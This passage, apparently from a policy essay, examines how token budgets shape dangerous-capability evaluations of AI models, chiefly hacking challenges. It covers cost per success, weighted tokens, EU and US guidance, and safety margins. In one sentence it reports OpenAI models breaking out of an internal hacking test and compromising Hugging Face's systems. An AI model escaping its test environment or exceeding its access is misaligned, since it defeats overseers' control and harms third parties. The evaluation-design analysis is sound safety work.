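|---|---|---|
| New input | $1.74 | $0.75 |
| Reread input, from the cache | $0.0145 | $0.075 |
| Output | $3.48 | $4.50 |

Suppose an agent rereads 10 million tokens, reads 500,000 new ones and writes 150,000. If every token counts equally, the total is 10.65 million. If tokens are weighted by DeepSeek's prices, with a new input token counting as 1, a reread token counts as 1/120 and an output token as 2, and the total is about 880,000. With GPT-5.4 mini's prices, those weights are 1/10 and 6, and the total is 2.4 million. The run would therefore fit under a cap of 1 million weighted tokens with DeepSeek's prices but far exceed it with GPT-5.4 mini's.

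In this example, CAISI's cap of 1 million weighted tokens would equal 4 to 12 million unweighted tokens. The example doesn't use CAISI's actual weights, but it shows why readers can't compare the cap directly with AISI's 50 million.

Token prices also differ between models, so an attacker with a fixed budget might do better with a cheaper model even if it performs worse than a more expensive one on the same number of tokens.

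McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at the same budgets across a large range. This keeps the comparison fair and shows whether the ranking depends on the budget. CAISI's scores at a single budget cannot show whether the ranking would change at another.

### Stopping where a success is cheapest

Irregular has proposed measuring cost per success, the amount a misuser would pay per completed task, including the cost of failed attempts. AISI suggests plotting it against the budget. Cost per success is high when the budget is very small, because few attempts succeed, and rises again when the budget is very large, because the evaluator keeps spending on attempts in which the model has already made a fatal mistake. AISI and Irregular both found that it was lowest at an intermediate budget on sets of difficult challenges.

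AISI's hypothetical model, which succeeds 5 percent of the time at 2 million tokens and 30 percent at 50 million, is enough for a worked example. AISI's average cost of $10 per run at the 50-million limit implies about $0.20 per million tokens if every run uses its full budget. Dividing the cost of an attempt by the success rate gives:

- at 2 million tokens: $0.20 × 2 ÷ 0.05 = $8
- at 50 million tokens: $0.20 × 50 ÷ 0.30 = $33

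The next table fills in other budgets, assuming that each doubling adds the same number of points.

| Budget (tokens) | Success rate | Cost per attempt | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 million | 1% | $0.24 | $23 |
| 2 million | 5% | $0.40 | $8.00 |
| 2.9 million | 7.9% | $0.58 | $7.35 |
| 10 million | 17.5% | $2.00 | $11.43 |
| 50 million | 30% | $10.00 | $33.33 |

The model uses the fewest tokens per success at a budget of about 2.9 million tokens, where it succeeds only 8 percent of the time. When the score rises with the logarithm of the budget, tokens per success are always lowest where the success rate equals the gain from multiplying the budget by e (about 2.72), which here is 7.8 points. An evaluator who stopped at 2.9 million tokens would report about a quarter of the success rate that the model reaches at 50 million.

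Assuming that every run uses its full budget somewhat overstates the larger budget's cost per success. If a run ends as soon as it succeeds, the average run under the 50-million-token cap uses about 39 million tokens on this curve, and cost per success falls from $33 to $26, which is still much higher than with the smaller budget.

AISI says that finding the budget with the lowest cost per success can maximise the capability estimate without overspending. In its own hypothetical example, these two aims conflict. The cheaper budget has a lower cost per success but shows much less capability, and $33 would not deter a serious attacker. An evaluator can use cost per success to measure how cheaply someone could use an ability, and a large budget to test whether the model has that ability at all.

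Cost matters for crimes that depend on volume. If an attack on a small target brought in $20, a criminal would make money at $8 per success and lose money at $33. For a single attack on a hospital or a power company, that difference would not matter.

An attacker could also spend the $10 on 25 short attempts instead of one long one. These would solve 72 percent of the tasks if all are equally hard for the model and the attempts are independent, but only 5 percent if the model always solves the same ones. The average cost per success is $8 in both cases, so evaluators have to calculate it for each task to tell them apart. It is undefined for tasks the model has never solved, and safety decisions often depend on those tasks.

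### The budgets in published tests

The table compares the limits in several published tests, the reasons behind them and whether scores had levelled off at the limit.

| Test | Limit per attempt | Reason given | Had scores levelled off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, hacking challenges | 1 million weighted tokens | Comparability between models | Not reported |
| AISI, time horizons on hacking tasks | 2.5 million tokens | With more, models fail too rarely to calculate a horizon | No, the frontier horizon was seven times as long at 50 million |
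| AISI, capture-the-flag tasks | 50 million tokens | Some tasks are solved only late in a run | No, for any of ten models |
| UK AISI and CAISI, The Last Ones | 100 million tokens | None, described as "standard" | For two of five models in AISI's analysis |
| McFadyen and colleagues, five benchmarks | 5–30 million tokens | Complexity of the tasks | On some benchmarks |
| METR, time horizons on software tasks | 8 million tokens, then 32 million | High enough for scores to level off | Apparently, for the one model retested |

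METR comes closest to choosing a budget for a stated reason and then checking that the reason holds. AISI's budget of 2.5 million is sensible for tracking progress over time, but results at that budget are not an estimate of what the models can do. Good evidence shows that AISI's budget of 50 million improves on smaller ones but is still too small to find the limit of the models' abilities.

Developers also report several kinds of limit. Anthropic limited the biology trial in its Opus 5 system card by hours and dollars. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares eight developers, reports that Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with flexible token limits for hacking and gave results over five attempts for some questions about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. In its worst-case study of gpt-oss, OpenAI based the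 budget on an imagined attacker.

A limit on dollars or hours helps readers judge what is within an attacker's means, but the number of tokens it allows changes with prices and chip speed, so readers also need the token count.

### What the European rules ask for

The European Code of Practice is voluntary. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers can show compliance in other ways, and the Commission's powers to request information, access models or order recalls were due to start on 2 August 2026.

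According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, Appendix 3.2 of the Code requires companies that sign it to use elicitation that is at least state of the art, minimises the risk of underestimating the model, and matches both the capabilities of potential misusers and the model's expected use. The listed examples include adapting test-time compute, along with rate limits, scaffolds, tools and further training.

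This comes close to requiring evaluators to base their budget on a particular actor's resources. A company that tested only with a typical customer's budget would struggle to argue that it had matched a well-funded criminal group. The Code's glossary supports this reading, since it defines elicitation as work that allows accurate measurement of the full range of capabilities "that can likely be attained". "Likely" rules out a budget that nobody could afford, and "full range" rules out one chosen only to save money.

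The Code also lists access to computing power, fast inference and the ability to run many copies in parallel as possible sources of risk. A company that tests one copy at ordinary speed therefore still has to consider what many fast copies could do.

The glossary gives examples of how a company can show that its tests are rigorous:

- For accuracy within the test, it can use large enough samples, disclose the parameters of the environment and repeat the test under different conditions.
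- For relevance outside the test, it can document how the environment differs from the real world.
- For reproducibility, it can securely give the EU's AI Office details of the computing environment and the elicitation methods.

If a company doesn't publish its hardware profile because its compute figures are commercially sensitive, a regulator could still check the profile, but outside researchers still couldn't interpret the score.

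### American and international guidance

CAISI published a draft guide to benchmark tests, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026 and took comments on it until 31 March. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* explains that the practices are voluntary and cover three stages: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) presents findings on how reliably agents perform, which a single average score can conceal.

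The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, built on the draft in July 2026. Its *Best Practice* (2026) takes three principles from the draft: comparability, relevance to real use, and cost control. According to the document, comparability can conflict with finding a model's best performance. Scoring should always be the same for every model, but how strictly to standardise prompts and settings depends on what the evaluator wants to learn.

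The guidance asks evaluators to choose a reasoning effort (how much the model is set to think) that suits the purpose of the test, and to report it. It also asks them to document the number of trials, the company that served the model, and any known details of how it did so. It warns that the number of attempts affects the result when a single success is enough.

The guidance also recommends that evaluators tune prompts and settings on one set of tasks and report results from another, because the best of many settings may have scored highest partly by luck. As a starting point, it suggests using 70 to 80 percent of the tasks for tuning and 20 to 30 percent for the final test.

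This advice is hard to follow when evaluating agents. With AISI's 71 capture-the-flag tasks, the final test would have only 14 to 21 tasks, each worth 5 to 7 percentage points. The separation also matters less for the total token cap than for settings that can raise or lower scores, such as how often to restart an agent. If the curve keeps each attempt's best score, raising the cap cannot lower it.

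The guidance does not cover agent tests, where large budgets matter most, but refers readers to other documents, including the NIST draft and a METR protocol. It also does not settle whether a cheaper version of an evaluation counts as good practice, or which steps an evaluator with little money should prioritize. An outside group that followed all of its reporting advice would still lack official guidance on how many tokens are enough.

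### Safety margins and retests

A result can also go out of date. A token budget that costs an attacker $10 today will cost less next year, and better scaffolds may get more from the same tokens. A developer can allow for this by leaving a safety margin, which means acting before the measured score reaches the danger threshold.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a developer could write margins for measurement uncertainty into the evaluation method in its policy. METR wrote the example for a hypothetical company, based it mainly on the EU Code, and says it does not consider the example state of the art or believe it reduces risks to acceptable levels.

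The size of a margin depends on what it has to cover. If 355 independent attempts give a success rate of 30 percent, chance alone makes that rate uncertain by about 5 points either way. Falling prices can matter more. According to earlier estimates, the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 per year. If the same money bought 5 to 10 times as many tokens, AISI's hypothetical model would gain 12 to 18 points in a year, which would use up a 10-point margin in seven to ten months.

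This calculation probably overstates the change for any one model, because much of the fall in price comes from newer models that do the same work more cheaply. It works better for estimating what $10 will buy an attacker next year from the best model available then.

A better scaffold can raise performance by more than a margin of this size covers. Anthropic found that an experimental scaffold more than doubled Opus 4.6's performance on one research task. A developer could decide in advance what would trigger a retest, such as the price per token halving or a scaffold raising scores on a small set of trial tasks. CSIS recommends that government agencies require recurring evaluations from the developers they buy from, and a reassessment whenever a model's performance changes materially.

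The margin should be larger for open-weight models. If a retest of a closed model gives a worrying result, the developer can restrict access. A developer can't take back published weights, so the original test has to allow for the cheaper chips and better scaffolds that people will use with the model later.

### Do large budgets exaggerate the risk?

One objection to very large budgets is that a model with unlimited attempts might complete almost any task, while real attackers run out of money, time or luck. The Last Ones makes it especially easy to keep trying. UK AISI and CAISI point out that the network has no active defenders or defensive tools, that the model is not penalized for setting off alarms, and that the designers deliberately included a path to the goal. A model that succeeds after 90 million tokens of trial and error might be caught within minutes on a well-defended network.

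In other fields, computation may not be the main obstacle, because a larger token budget does not supply materials or practical skill. CSIS describes a laboratory trial with 153 participants in which AI models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed a multi-stage biological procedure.

These are good reasons to doubt that a model that succeeds in the test would also succeed in a real attack, but a smaller token cap would not fix the problem. Tokens are a poor measure of how visible an attack is. A model can use 50 million tokens studying a program's source code on its own machine without alerting anyone, or it can set off an alarm with its first login attempt. An evaluator who wants realism should add defenders to the network and limit failed logins. Lowering the token cap would mostly penalise models that think longer before they act.

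Ordinary criminals could also easily pay for budgets of this size, at $85 an attempt. The objection is stronger against budgets thousands of times larger, which only states and large developers could afford.

Some actors of concern do have that much compute. CSIS describes how OpenAI's models broke out of an internal hacking test in July 2026 and compromised Hugging Face's systems. Those models were running on a developer's own hardware. A budget based on the compute available to a criminal would be too small for a model that acts on its own inside such a company.

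An evaluator who uses a large budget can also report the score at every smaller budget from the same runs, although an agent may work differently when it knows its limit. A reader who thinks $10 is realistic can use the score at that budget. If the evaluator had stopped at $10, there would be no results for a reader who worries about a richer attacker.

### What a justified budget statement would contain

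AISI asks evaluators to publish their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time, so that readers can tell a weak model from a tight test. A reader also needs the reason for the limits and some evidence that they serve it. A useful statement would include:

- the decision the test should inform, and the actor whose resources it represents;
- the limit per attempt and the number of attempts per task, with the weights if some tokens count more than others;
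- the cost at dated prices, the scaffold and the other parts of the hardware profile;
- the score at several budgets, the gain over the last doubling and the share of attempts that reached a limit;
- the cost per success, with tasks the model never solved listed separately;
- the safety margin and the changes that would lead to a retest.

For AISI's hypothetical model, such a statement could be short. The evaluator would explain that the test represents a criminal group able to spend thousands of dollars on one target, and that each attempt had a budget of 50 million tokens, which cost about $10 in March 2026. The model succeeded in 30 percent of attempts, so each success cost about $33 if every attempt used its full budget. The score was still rising by 5.4 percentage points with each doubling of the token budget, so 30 percent is a lower bound for this group, which could afford much longer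 attempts and hundreds of them. The evaluator would repeat the test if token prices halved or a better scaffold appeared.
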